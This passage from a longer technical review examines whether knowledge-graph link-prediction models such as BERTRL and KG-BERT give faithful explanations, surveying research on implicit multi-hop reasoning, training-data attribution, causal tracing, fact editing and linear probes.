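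The paper's evidence about the model comes from the search, which measures changes in the model's score. Ma and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean a comparison between the embedding model and a second network they trained to imitate its scores. On WN-18, a graph of relations between words, the imitation had a Hits@1 of 29.47% and the original 29.38%. But two models can be equally accurate while getting different questions right, or the same ones for different reasons.

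### Recalled facts and inferred facts

The right explanation also depends on whether the model recalled the answer or worked it out. The natural explanation for BERT's answer about the cast of *Jackie Brown* is the Wikipedia article if BERT learned the cast there, or the path's facts and the rule that joins them if it inferred the answer from the path.

Database researchers made a similar distinction in *Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001), between where-provenance, the location that a piece of data came from, and why-provenance, the source data that influenced its presence in a result. Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan (2009), in *Provenance in Databases*, illustrate this with a travel website and a query for the names and phone numbers of agencies that offer boat tours. The phone number for BayTours comes from one cell in a table, which is its where-provenance. BayTours is in the list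 because of two rows taken together, one for the agency and one for a boat tour, and these are its why-provenance. A third kind, how-provenance, also records how the rows were combined.

In a database, a program can work out all of this from the query. It can't do so from the result alone, because two queries that always return the same results can have different provenance, depending on how they are written. BERT has no written query to inspect.

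In drug repurposing, whether a model recalled or inferred a prediction affects what a pharmacologist should check. If the model recalled that vincristine helps with muscle cancer, the pharmacologist needs the study that reported it. If the model inferred this from the drug's effect on kidney cancer, the pharmacologist needs to check whether the two cancers are similar enough to support the inference. Showing a path for a recalled answer would present reasoning the model never used and leave out the study the pharmacologist needs.

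### Four hard cases

If BERT ignores the path and scores the names, the path through Robert is unfaithful, even though it is readable, its facts are in Freebase, and people may find it plausible. Partial reliance, where the names also affect the score, is harder to classify. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that researchers will always find inputs on which an explanation differs from the model's reasoning, because an explanation simplifies that reasoning and loses information. They therefore want measures of how faithful an explanation is, so that a method could be faithful enough for some tasks or inputs and not for others.

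A path can also consist of true facts joined by a weak rule, as the shared award nomination shows. Lv and colleagues describe a model that correctly predicted that Chuck Connors died of natural causes, using a path through Los Angeles. A person's city has little to do with the manner of death, but many people die in Los Angeles and most deaths are natural. They reject the path because it is only statistically related to the answer. But a model trained to predict labels may well rely on such associations. If it does, the path accurately describes how the model reached its prediction, even though the reasoning is poor, and a more convincing path would describe it less accurately.

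Sometimes either of two paths is enough to support a result. BayTours offers two boat tours, and deleting either one from the database would leave the agency in the list. Similarly, if *Jackie Brown* had a second path with a score of 0.94, removing the winning path would lower the film's score only from 0.95 to 0.94. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) distinguishes sufficiency (whether the prediction survives changes to everything outside the explanation) from necessity (whether the prediction changes when the explanation does). Each of the film's two paths would be sufficient for a high score, but neither would be necessary. BERTRL shows only the winning path, so a flaw in that path does not mean that the prediction has no other support. This is a problem for the advice to discard a drug candidate when its best path makes no sense.

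Finally, a convincing path can lead to a wrong answer. Suppose BERTRL had ranked Film A first, though Chris was not in it. The path would have been the same apart from the title, so anyone who accepted it for *Jackie Brown* would have little reason to reject it for Film A. If the path is faithful, it could help a developer see that the model gives too much weight to award nominations. But it could make the mistake harder to spot for someone who only wants the answer. *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (2020) reports many cases in which the response and explanation did not answer the question but were plausible enough for users to accept them.

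### The argument for paths in five premises

Zha and colleagues don't set out their argument step by step, but it needs five premises:

1. The path is readable.
2. It is the path that scored highest.
3. The score depends on the path's content.
4. The score depends on that content through the rule a reader would infer.
5. Memorised knowledge offers nothing comparable.

If all five premises are true, path-reading models can explain their predictions in a way that triple-only models cannot. BERTRL's design largely guarantees the first two, but the other three need evidence. The 84% rating measures plausibility, which is not one of the premises. It gives the fourth a little indirect support because it suggests that readers can usually find a sensible rule in the path, but it doesn't show that BERT used that rule.

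The strongest objection to premise 1 is that Zha and colleagues simplified the text of their example. Freebase's relation names look more like "/person/spouse_s./marriage/spouse". Better labels would fix this, but a path through the gene TP53 will still be readable only to people who know some biology.

Premise 2 is true of BERTRL by design, but the winning score also reflects the names in the text. BERTRL never uses BERT to score a triple without a path, so there is no baseline for measuring how much the path contributed to the 0.95. The premise doesn't apply to K-Paths and RoG, which don't score paths individually.

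The main objection to premise 3 is that the model may be relying on the names rather than the path. KG-BERT receives no path, yet it reached a Hits@1 of 0.341 on inductive FB15k-237, far above chance. BERTRL's 0.541 suggests that paths help on average, although part of the gain may come from giving candidates without a path the minimum score. Testing whether a particular prediction depended on its path requires changing the path and scoring the triple again.

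Premise 4 is harder to establish, because a score can depend on a path's content in a way no reader would guess. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, examined systems in which one component selects words from a text and a second makes a prediction from those words alone. Researchers had considered the selected words faithful because the second component saw nothing else. But the selection can itself carry a signal, for instance if the first component selects words near the beginning of positive reviews and near the end of negative ones.

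To test whether the positions of the selected words could reveal a system's decision, they trained another network on those positions without the words. On film reviews, it predicted one system's decisions correctly 69% of the time, against 50% by chance. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove the system used the positions, only that it could have. They call an explanation a Trojan explanation if it carries information in a way its readers don't expect.

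Something similar could happen in BERTRL. BERT might use the phrase "nominated for same award with" only as evidence that Chris works in film, which would raise the score of any film, whether or not Robert was in it. The score would then depend on the path's content, but not in the way a reader would assume.

Even if BERT used the expected rule, that rule would explain only part of the ranking. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another. Elmo's thirst explains why he drank something, but not why he chose water over tea. Likewise, the path through Robert could explain why *Jackie Brown* ranked above films with no link to Chris, but not why it ranked above Film A.

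One objection to premise 5 is that a recalled fact has its own explanation, such as the document it came from or the part of the weights that stores it. Zha and colleagues did not look for either in KG-BERT, so their paper gives no direct evidence for this premise.

After KG-BERT has scored a triple, a search program could easily find a path between the two entities and print it next to the answer. The path would be readable, traceable and often plausible, but it would be unfaithful by design, as Wallat and colleagues say of systems that add citations after writing the answer. BERTRL's explanations are better than this only if its scores depend on what the paths contain. Even then, they support a reader's account of the prediction only if the scores depend on the paths in the way the reader expects.

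## How facts stored in the weights produce a prediction

Zha and colleagues described KG-BERT as memorising the knowledge graph and reasoning implicitly. Whether memorised knowledge offers anything comparable to a reasoning path depends on what this implicit reasoning consists of. Researchers have since studied implicit reasoning in models trained on facts they controlled.

### What training on a triple changes

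Fine-tuning stores a triple by changing the model's weights, not by saving a record that anyone can look up. Suppose KG-BERT receives (Steve Jobs, founded, Apple Inc.) during fine-tuning and gives it a probability of 0.6. The loss is −log 0.6, or about 0.51. The training program calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the loss, then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. After several passes, the probability might be 0.99 and the loss 0.01. With these adjusted weights, the model gives the triple a high score without any other facts in its input.

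Models that generate text, such as GPT and Llama, learn to complete triples instead of classifying them as true or false. Given the head and the relation, they assign a probability to every possible next token, and training raises the probability of the tail.

Training on each triple adjusts the same weights, so it also changes the scores of other triples, including some that are not in the training data. This allows a triple-only model to give a useful score to a missing fact.

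A high score for a trained triple shows only that the model can repeat it. A high score for an untrained triple is harder to interpret. The fact may have been in the pre-training text, and the model is still repeating it. The model may have learned a general pattern, such as that "acts in film" is followed by a film and not a city. Or it may have combined several stored facts, much as a person would when following a reasoning path. Researchers can separate these causes only if they know what the model trained on, so most of the experiments below use invented facts or small models trained from scratch on symbols.

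### One adapter per film

Pulici and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning puts a graph's facts into the weights or only teaches a model to use facts when they are in the prompt. They used Qwen3.5-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, and 150 films from MetaQA, a film graph that comes with questions. Each film has its own LoRA adapter, a set of add-on weights. The adapter adds the product of two much smaller matrices to the original weight matrix W₀, so that W = W₀ + BA. Training changes only B and A.

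Each adapter was trained on eight questions and answers about its film, with the film's triples written out as text, and tested on four other questions. In the closed-book test, the prompt contained a question but no facts. For relations that normally have a single answer, such as director or release year, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 0.007 without an adapter to 0.250 with one.

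Terser answers might have explained some of this gain, so they also tried the wrong adapters on 30 of the films:

| Weights added to the model | Exactly correct | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.017 | |
| Adapter with random, untrained weights | 0.000 | −0.017 |
| Another film's adapter | 0.017 | 0.000 |
| The film's own adapter | 0.300 | +0.283 |

Only training on the film's own data helped, which is good evidence that the adapter held facts about that film. The adapter of a similar film, sometimes one by the same director, gave no gain. But the experiment locates the facts only coarsely, because Pulici and colleagues put each film's facts in a separate adapter, and every adapter alters matrices throughout the network. The result doesn't identify which of those alterations hold the director's name. A model fine-tuned on a whole graph at once also doesn't separate facts this way.

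Pulici and colleagues give two possible reasons why other films' adapters didn't help, and their experiment can't distinguish them. Similar films usually have different directors, so one film's adapter may not contain the answer for another. Alternatively, training may store each film's facts in a form that the model can't retrieve through another film's adapter. They also warn that the comparison could easily have missed a small benefit, because the model without an adapter knew almost nothing about these films.

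The held-out questions were new, but the text used to train each adapter already contained their answers. The adapters were therefore repeating facts from training, and even with the right adapter, 70% of the answers were wrong. The experiment doesn't show how a model predicts a fact it wasn't trained on. Pulici and colleagues tried merging adapters for two-step questions, but neither film's data contained the answers, so they reported no result.

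### Predictions that resemble a sum over paths

Some evidence suggests that when a model predicts facts it was not trained on, its predictions resemble the output of a program that follows paths. Wang, Amayuelas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Reasoning Ability of Language Models*, trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on knowledge graphs. They gave every entity and relation its own new token, so the model could not rely on names or earlier training.

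A program made the training text by starting at a random entity and repeatedly moving to a random neighbour, up to a maximum number of steps. It wrote each step as a triple, so each walk became a short paragraph of linked facts. In the test, the model had to predict the tail of a triple missing from the graph, given its head and relation.

They compared the model's answers with an explicit calculation over paths. Let h be a rule, meaning a sequence of relations such as "neighbour of, then located in". The score of a candidate tail e₂ for the head e₁ and the relation r is:

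S(e₂ | e₁, r) = sum over rules h of w_r(h) × P(e₂ | e₁, h)

Here P is the probability that a random walk from e₁ follows the rule and ends at e₂, and w_r(h) is the rule's weight as evidence for r. The weights were fitted to the known triples, and the scores were divided by 0.01 and converted to probabilities with a softmax.

In this made-up example, a country's continent is missing from the graph. The country has four links, all to neighbouring countries, three in Europe and one in Asia. Each neighbour has five links, one of them to its continent. Each path therefore has a probability of 1/4 × 1/5, or 0.05, which gives Europe a total of 0.15 and Asia 0.05. If the rule's weight is 0.2, the scores are 0.03 and 0.01. With only these two candidates, the probabilities are about 88% for Europe and 12% for Asia. This method sums all three paths to Europe, whereas BERTRL takes the maximum and would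 use only the best one.

Wang and colleagues measured the gap between the two sets of probabilities with the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. They used two graphs, Countries, which is small and has two relations, and UMLS, a medical graph with 49. The language model's probabilities were closer to the weighted sum than to a version that gave every rule the same weight, which suggests the model had learned to treat some rules as better evidence than others. On Countries, its accuracy approached that of the weighted sum as the training walks got longer. On UMLS, it was more accurate than the weighted sum, perhaps because it could weight a rule differently for different head entities.

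This comparison concerns outputs, and a network's outputs can match a sum over paths even if the network doesn't compute that sum. Wang and colleagues themselves call their account one of many valid explanations.

Accuracy also depended on the arrangement of the facts. It was much higher with walks of up to five steps than with one-step walks, which made the training text a series of unconnected triples. KG-BERT's fine-tuning data is much more like the one-step version.

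In a later study with the same first author, *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2026) used only separate triples. They generated graphs from hidden rules two to four steps long. One of their examples is that a father's father is a grandfather. A typical graph had 100,000 training triples, 10,000 entities, 100 relations and 50 rules. They trained Llama-style models from scratch on these triples and tested them on 1,000 held-out triples, each of which followed from the training triples by one of the rules. The model had to choose the right tail from ten options, so guessing would score 10%.

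The models could infer some of the missing triples, and they did better, up to a point, when more of the training triples could be deduced from others. Some of this success may have come from simple elimination rather than from following a rule, since the nine wrong options were random entities and a model could have ruled out some of them as the wrong kind for the relation.

The study also found that larger models fitted the 310,116 triples of FB15k-237 more closely, but their accuracy on unseen triples peaked at a certain model size and then fell. From the synthetic graphs, Wang, Tan and colleagues estimated that a model can reason reliably over about 0.008 bits of information per parameter, compared with an earlier estimate of 2 bits per parameter for plain storage. They point out that the two figures measure information in different ways, so the ratio between them is only suggestive.

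### Finding a path without taking its steps

*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which a model uses a memorised path but probably doesn't follow it step by step. The graph is star-shaped, with many separate paths of equal length leading outwards from one central node, and its links have no relation names. The model memorises every link as a pair of nodes. It is then given the node at the outer end of a path and has to name the first node after the centre on that path.

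Predicting the first node of a path should be hard, because the only obvious method is to trace the path backwards from the end, one link at a time, without writing out the intermediate steps. The test paths shared no links with the paths in the path-finding examples. After training on 75% of the paths, models still predicted the first node of unseen paths with up to 100% accuracy, on graphs of up to 50,000 nodes and with some paths ten steps long.

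Noroozizadeh and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two ways of memorising links. In associative memory, the vectors for the nodes are arbitrary, and a separate matrix W records which pairs are linked. The score for a link between u and v is Φ(u)ᵀWΦ(v), where Φ(u) is the vector for u. Finding a distant node then takes one lookup per link. In geometric memory, the vectors reflect the shape of the graph, and the score is Φ(u)·Φ(v), which is high when the two vectors point in similar directions. If all the nodes on a path have similar vectors, the model can find the right first node in one step by picking the centre's neighbour whose vector is most similar to the end node's.

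The vectors in the trained models had this structure. The vector for the last node of a path was closer to the vector for that path's first node than to those for the first nodes of other paths. The structure also appeared in models trained only on single links, with no path-finding examples, so these models had combined facts about pairs of nodes into information about whole paths.

In such a model, the answer depends on every link of the path because those links shaped the vectors during training. But the model may not process the links one after another when it computes the answer. In that case, a printed path would correctly identify the facts behind the answer but misdescribe the calculation.

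It is unclear how far this extends to knowledge graphs. Noroozizadeh and colleagues used artificial symbols and very regular graphs, and their models needed to memorise each link in both directions when the graphs were large. The researchers describe earlier results on similar questions in natural language as limited or mixed.

### When a model knows two facts but cannot combine them

Those mixed results come mostly from two-step questions. If a model has stored the facts that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in the city of Showing, it should be able to answer "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" The question doesn't mention Hay, who is the bridge between the two facts.

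In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on facts about 693 invented couples and their birthplaces. For 450 of the couples, the training data also included a two-step question, which asked where a person's spouse was born, and its answer, so that the models could learn to combine the two facts. The other 243 couples were for testing. The models recalled the individual facts almost perfectly and did well on the two-step questions when they could write out the intermediate step. When they had to answer immediately, their accuracy was no better than chance.

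A language model processes text through a series of layers, and the model may have failed because it stored the second fact in an earlier layer than the first. By the time it had identified Hay, it would have passed the layer that held her birthplace. Balesni and colleagues tested this by training the marriages into the lower layers of Llama 3 and the birthplaces into higher ones, but the model still failed. They suspect that a model represents Hay as an answer in a form unsuitable for looking up another fact about her.

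The models could, however, combine two facts that had appeared in the same training document or were both in the prompt. They could also sometimes combine an invented fact with one learned in pre-training. For instance, after learning that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, Llama 3 could sometimes name the language's creator. It answered about 20% of such questions correctly. No document could have contained these answers, so a model can combine facts from its weights without writing out the steps, though not reliably.

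*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) narrowed the problem down using an eight-layer model trained from scratch on symbols. The model could answer new two-step questions if the second fact had been part of other two-step examples in training, but failed if it had seen that fact only on its own.

Zhang and colleagues found that the errors arose in the upper layers. The lower layers identified the bridge correctly even when the final answer was wrong. When the model learned Hay's birthplace from a sentence that named her, the lower layers looked up the fact and the upper layers only converted the result into a word. A two-step question requires the upper layers to do a lookup too, which they had not been trained to do for that fact. The researchers largely fixed this by giving the upper layers extra training on single facts, or by running the text through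 the same layers twice.

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, found the same limit in ordinary sentences. They trained GPT-2 models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. The models answered 97% of single-fact questions but only about 1% of two-step ones. The researchers then added sentences that combined two facts, for some of the people only:

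| Form of the added training text | Two-step accuracy, people covered by it | Two-step accuracy, everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences that name the bridge | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Sentences that leave out the bridge | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| Both kinds of sentence | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| Both kinds, as sentences and as triples | 0.76 | 0.01 |

The people in the middle column had not appeared in the fine-tuning questions, so the models had learned more than a list of answers. But the skill never carried over to people the added text left out. Sentences naming the bridge didn't help on their own, even though they spelled out the reasoning. Karmim and colleagues suggest that such text lets a model learn direct associations, while the test requires it to find the bridge itself.

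Adapters may have the same limit. A theorem in *Position* (2025), a paper on reusing LoRA adapters, suggests that combining an adapter trained on who is married to whom with one trained on where people live would not enable a model to say where someone's spouse lives. If so, merging the film adapters would not have enabled the model to answer two-step questions, even with suitable data.

The most recent study suggests that a change of architecture can help, but that normal training may undo it. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, gave models two separate graphs of 500 entities each. They trained them on all 10,000 facts but on two-step examples from only one graph. On two-step questions about the other graph, a standard model and two models that reuse their layers never got more than 1.2% right. (One of these two was a plain looped model much like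 the one that had worked for Zhang and colleagues. Zhang and Chen note that such a model needs many more two-step examples than they gave it.)

The same paper then introduces a model that runs the text through its layers twice and, between the two passes, turns the bridge back into an ordinary word vector. One version reached 98% to 100% accuracy and stayed near there when training rewarded only the final answer. When the same version was trained to predict every token, as language models normally are, its accuracy peaked at 78% on average and then fell, ending anywhere between 14% and 86%. During the fall, the model could still recall both facts.

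Large pre-trained models do better than these small ones, at least on short chains. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, October 2026) tested open models, with their written reasoning switched off, on facts from Wikidata, after checking that each model knew each fact separately. Versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron answered 37% to 64% of two-step questions from memory, but at most 12% of those with four or more steps. When the prompt supplied the facts under invented names, all three answered every two-step question correctly. The scores from memory may be too high, because some of the combined answers could have been in the pre-training text.

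These failures don't necessarily contradict the successes with missing triples. Random walks place linked facts next to each other, and Balesni and colleagues found that models can combine facts from the same document. In the graphs with hidden rules, many training triples were conclusions of those rules, so many of the entities probably appeared in worked examples. The star-shaped graphs are the exception, because none of the path-finding examples involved the test paths. A model seems most likely to combine stored facts if training has already given it some basis for connecting them.

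### Reasons that the output does not show

Suppose KG-BERT gives the triple (Chris, acts in film, Jackie Brown) a high score. The score may come from the film's cast list, stored in BERT's weights, or from combining a fact about Chris and Robert with a fact about Robert and the film. The names may also have similar vectors because they appeared in similar texts. The score is a single number, so it doesn't show which of these produced it.

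The two-step experiments make the second possibility less likely if BERT learned the two facts from separate documents, and more plausible if one article mentioned both. None of these experiments used BERT or tested yes-or-no judgements, so they can't show which of the three possibilities is most common in KG-BERT.

A triple-only prediction can therefore depend on the same facts as a path that BERTRL displays. "Implicit" means only that the program doesn't show these facts.

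This weakens the premise that memorised knowledge offers nothing comparable to a reasoning path. But a pharmacologist checking a drug prediction can make little use of a hidden reason unless techniques for inspecting the weights or tracing the training data can reveal it.

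## What can be learned about a prediction made from memory

Zha and colleagues marked TuckER and KG-BERT as not explainable because neither displays a path. But researchers can look for the reason for a prediction after a model has made it, by changing the model's training data or inspecting the numbers inside it. Premise 5, that memorised knowledge offers nothing comparable to a path, is true only if these techniques fail.

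### Deleting a fact and training again

If a model predicts a link because of certain facts in its training data, a model trained without those facts should rank the link lower. *eXpath* (Shi, Sun and Tong, 2024) applied this test to embedding models such as TransE, which do not take paths as input.

One example comes from a graph of materials, in which a model predicts that the solvent for the material BEMHUX is dichloromethane. Older methods explain this prediction with single facts about BEMHUX. eXpath also offers paths, one of which is that the paper reporting BEMHUX also reports BEMHIL, whose solvent is dichloromethane. A chemist can see why this might matter, since one team may well have used the same solvent for both materials.

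To find its explanation, eXpath goes through four steps:

1. It searches the training graph for chains of up to three triples between the head and the tail, and keeps only their sequences of relations.
2. It drops sequences that seem irrelevant to the model. For this it makes a copy of the head entity that lacks all facts with the sequence's first relation, trains a vector for the copy alone, and checks whether the triple's score falls. It does the same for the tail.
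3. It treats each remaining sequence as a rule and counts how often the rule holds in the training graph. It also collects simpler rules, for example that a film in the anime genre is in Japanese.
4. It scores each fact about the head or tail by the rules that the fact supports, and returns the best fact, or up to four, with the paths behind them.

In the last step, a fact's score is 1 − ∏(1 − c × w), where c is a rule's confidence and w is the fact's importance within that rule. A fact that supports two rules with c × w of 0.5 and 0.4 gets 1 − 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.7. Several weak reasons can therefore add up, whereas BERTRL takes only the maximum.

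Shi and colleagues then deleted the chosen facts and retrained the whole model with the same settings. They did this for 100 well-predicted test facts in each of twelve combinations of model and dataset, and averaged five runs. Their main measure is the relative fall in MRR, 1 − (new MRR / original MRR), so a drop from 0.8 to 0.4 counts as 0.5. The table gives averages over the twelve combinations and includes two rival methods.

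| Method | Facts deleted per prediction | Fall in Hits@1 | Fall in MRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelpie | One | 0.495 | 0.376 |
| KGEAttack | One | 0.585 | 0.492 |
| eXpath | One | 0.611 | 0.494 |
| Kelpie | Up to four | 0.691 | 0.590 |
| eXpath | Up to four | 0.785 | 0.663 |

Deleting a single fact picked by eXpath roughly halved the MRR, which is strong evidence that the models relied on the facts it picked. Deleting an arbitrary fact would not have had this effect. Criage, an older method that roughly approximates each fact's effect, produced an average fall of only 0.085 on the two models it can handle. But eXpath's lead over KGEAttack is tiny when each method may delete only one fact.

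The effect of deleting facts also differed greatly between graphs, which the averages don't show. Deleting one fact lowered MRR by 0.77 to 0.89 on WN18, the word graph, but by only 0.13 to 0.23 on FB15k-237. WN18 has about 3.5 training facts for every entity and FB15k-237 has about 19, so FB15k-237 probably contains other facts that support the same prediction. Even deleting four facts lowered MRR on FB15k-237 by only 0.26 to 0.45.

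Retraining tests whether the model relied on the deleted facts, but not whether it combined them as the displayed path suggests. If the BEMHUX prediction fails after the model is retrained without the link between BEMHUX and its paper, the model relied on that link, but it may not have combined the link with BEMHIL's solvent. The rule's confidence is calculated by counting cases in the graph, so it would be the same for any model trained on that graph. The filter in step 2 does use the model, but only to check one relation at a time.

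Researchers could fine-tune KG-BERT again in the same way, leaving out the triple that puts Robert in *Jackie Brown*. But the Wikipedia article on the film would still have shaped BERT's weights during pre-training, and repeating the pre-training for every question is impractical. In the inductive setting, the fine-tuning data contain no facts about the test entities, so there is nothing to leave out.

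### Fitting a simple model to the scores

*LinkLogic* (Kumar-Singh, Polleti and colleagues, 2024) explains an embedding model without retraining it. For the triple (Maria Mozart, parent, Leopold Mozart), it adds random noise to the vectors for Maria and Leopold 1,000 times, and the model's score for the triple changes slightly each time. It also uses the same noisy vectors to score nearby paths, such as the one from Maria to her mother Anna to Anna's husband Leopold. A path's score is the average of −log(1 − f) over its triples, where f is the model's plausibility score, between 0 and 1, for a triple.

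The program then looks for a weighted sum of path scores that tracks the triple's score:

triple's score ≈ β₁ × (score of path 1) + β₂ × (score of path 2) + …

The weights β cannot be negative, and a penalty pushes most of them to zero. The paths that keep a positive weight form the explanation, and anyone can read a path such as "Maria's mother is Anna, and Anna is married to Leopold". For true facts from Freebase, an average of 1.9 paths kept a positive weight, and each explanation took under ten seconds to produce.

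Kumar-Singh and colleagues used R² to measure how well the weighted sum matches the model. R² is the share of the variation in the triple's score that the sum accounts for on noisy copies it was not fitted to. The mean was 0.29 for true facts, so the explanation missed most of what moved the score. It was 0.01 for false facts, but the embedding model had given these an average score of 0.03, so there was little to explain. The study did not single out the false triples that the model rated highly, though a developer would want to see them.

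The LinkLogic paper also introduces a benchmark of 6,260 parent triples with paths that common sense would accept. A path through a sibling's parent gets full marks because it guarantees the conclusion, and a path through the other parent's spouse gets half. LinkLogic's top path did about 40% better on this benchmark than a simple ranking by path score. The benchmark tests plausibility, so if an embedding model relied on Maria and Leopold having lived in the same city, a method that correctly reported this would lose marks.

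LinkLogic's paths may also contain triples that are missing from the graph, if the model scores them highly. Such a path may describe the model well, but a reader could not look up the missing triples in the graph.

### Finding the training text behind an answer

For a large language model, deleting a document and training again costs far too much, so researchers estimate what would happen instead. Training-data attribution ranks documents by their estimated effect on one output. The best-known method uses influence functions:

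influence of document z = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, f for the log probability of the answer, and L for the model's loss on the document. The two gradients, written ∇, give the directions in which changing the weights would raise f and L. H describes how sharply the training loss curves around the current weights. A positive result means that counting the document more heavily in training would have made the answer more likely.

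In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) scaled an approximation of influence functions up to models with 52 billion parameters. They found that a document's influence fell to almost nothing if it mentioned the key phrases in the opposite order from the question and answer. A training sentence that names a film and then its actor may therefore have little influence on the model's answer when the question names the actor and asks for the film.

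Tracing a prediction to training data produces a list of passages that a layperson can read, but an influential passage need not state the fact. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) searched an 8-billion-parameter model's training text, over 160 billion tokens, for passages that influenced its answers. To check the results, they trained the model a little further on each retrieved passage and measured how much the answer's probability rose. Their gradient method found passages with more effect on the answer than those found by BM25, a keyword search that ignores the model, but BM25 was better at finding passages that contained the fact.

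A citation can have either of these two properties, faithfulness and traceability, without the other. The pharmacologist who wants to know whether vincristine helps with muscle cancer may find the keyword search more useful, since it could turn up the study that reported it. Such searches can also be quick. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) matches a model's output word for word against trillions of tokens of its training text within seconds, for models whose developers have published that text. Most developers of commercial models have not, so outsiders can't use either approach on those models.

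### Locating and editing a stored fact

In 2022 it looked as though researchers might be able to point to the part of a network that held a given fact. Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced causal tracing that year in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Given a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", they ran the model three ways:

1. They ran it normally and saved all its activations, the numbers each layer produces. The model answered "Seattle".
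2. They added noise to the words "Space Needle", which made "Seattle" much less likely.
3. They repeated the noisy run, but restored the saved activations at one position in one layer, and measured how far the probability of "Seattle" recovered.

Repeating the third run for every position and layer gives a heat map. On GPT-2 XL, the map lit up in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name. Meng and colleagues concluded that these layers look up facts about the subject, and they backed this with an editing method, ROME. It treats one weight matrix W as a store in which a key vector k, for the Space Needle, retrieves a value vector v. To insert a new fact, ROME computes:

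W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Including C, which summarises the other keys, limits the damage to other facts. Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v, so the edited model can give another city as the Space Needle's location, even when the question is reworded.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a successful edit confirms where a model stores a fact. The researchers edited facts at many different layers and found that the tracing results were almost no help in choosing the layer. Edits often worked well in layers where tracing had found little. Once the researchers knew which layer an edit was in, they could predict whether it would succeed almost as well without the tracing result for that particular fact. Later layers process the output of earlier ones, so an edit can override a fact from somewhere other than where the model stores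 it.

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2024) found that after a fact was edited, models often failed to update other facts that follow from the new one. For example, if an edit gives somebody a new father, the person's siblings should change too.

By late 2026 the idea that each fact is stored in one location had lost support. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, cite a companion study that found facts spread over many neurons, though still in an interpretable way. They also examined methods meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks, and most of these appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Weights are therefore poorly suited to deletion tests, whereas a triple removed from a prompt is known to be gone.

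A heat map of layers and positions would mean nothing to a pharmacologist. Even a perfectly accurate one would only show where the model stores the claim about vincristine, and the pharmacologist needs to know what evidence supports the claim.

### Knowledge that a model can build on

The form in which a model stores a relation may reveal more than where the relation is stored. Mehri and Schütze studied this in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (October 2026), using made-up relations. They took a relation that the model already knew, such as the continent of a place, and replaced each answer with a random animal, so that every place in Europe went with "crab" and every place in Asia with "zebra". They fine-tuned the model on some of the places, without explaining the scheme, and asked about the others. A model that has learned Paris → crab can get Munich →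 crab right only by using what it already knows about Munich.

Before the fine-tuning, they measured how easily a simple program called a linear probe could read the original relation from the model. The probe takes the activations at a place name, such as "Paris", compresses them to 16 numbers, and computes a weighted sum of those numbers for each continent. Its answer is the continent with the highest sum. If the probe is right about places it was not fitted to, the relation is linearly readable.

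Across 70 relations, readability before fine-tuning correlated with success afterwards at 0.87 to 0.92 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship) in each of eleven models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. How well a model could recall the original relation correlated less strongly with success, at 0.63 to 0.74, so a model can state a fact correctly and still be unable to use it for anything new. When the researchers controlled for readability, the correlations for recall fell to between 0.40 and 0.58, whereas those for readability remained at 0.79 to 0.86 after they controlled for recall.

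The probe also helped explain some of the fine-tuned model's mistakes. If the model answers "zebra" for Munich, and "zebra" stands for Asia, one can check whether the probe ranked Asia highly for Munich. The wrong answer was among the probe's top three in 21.5% of such errors, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled the wrong answers among the places. It was among the pre-trained model's top three in 11.5% of errors, compared with 7.3% when shuffled.

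This applies directly to triple-only models in the inductive setting, where a developer could run the probe first to find out which relations are likely to generalise. But the probe scores a whole relation, so it doesn't explain why the model chose *Jackie Brown*. Mehri and Schütze also did not test whether making a relation more linear improves generalisation, so linearity and generalisation could have a common cause that their controls missed.

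### Following a two-step answer through the layers

A model that infers an answer from two stored facts may compute something very like a reasoning path, and researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, have observed this in one model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model continued with "Austin", without writing out any steps.

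Circuit tracing starts by training a substitute for parts of the network. The substitute is built from features, units that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing, such as mentions of Texas. For a given prompt, a program calculates how strongly each active feature contributed to the others and to the answer, and discards the weak connections. Researchers name and group the remaining features after reading examples of what activates them. The result is a diagram called an attribution graph.

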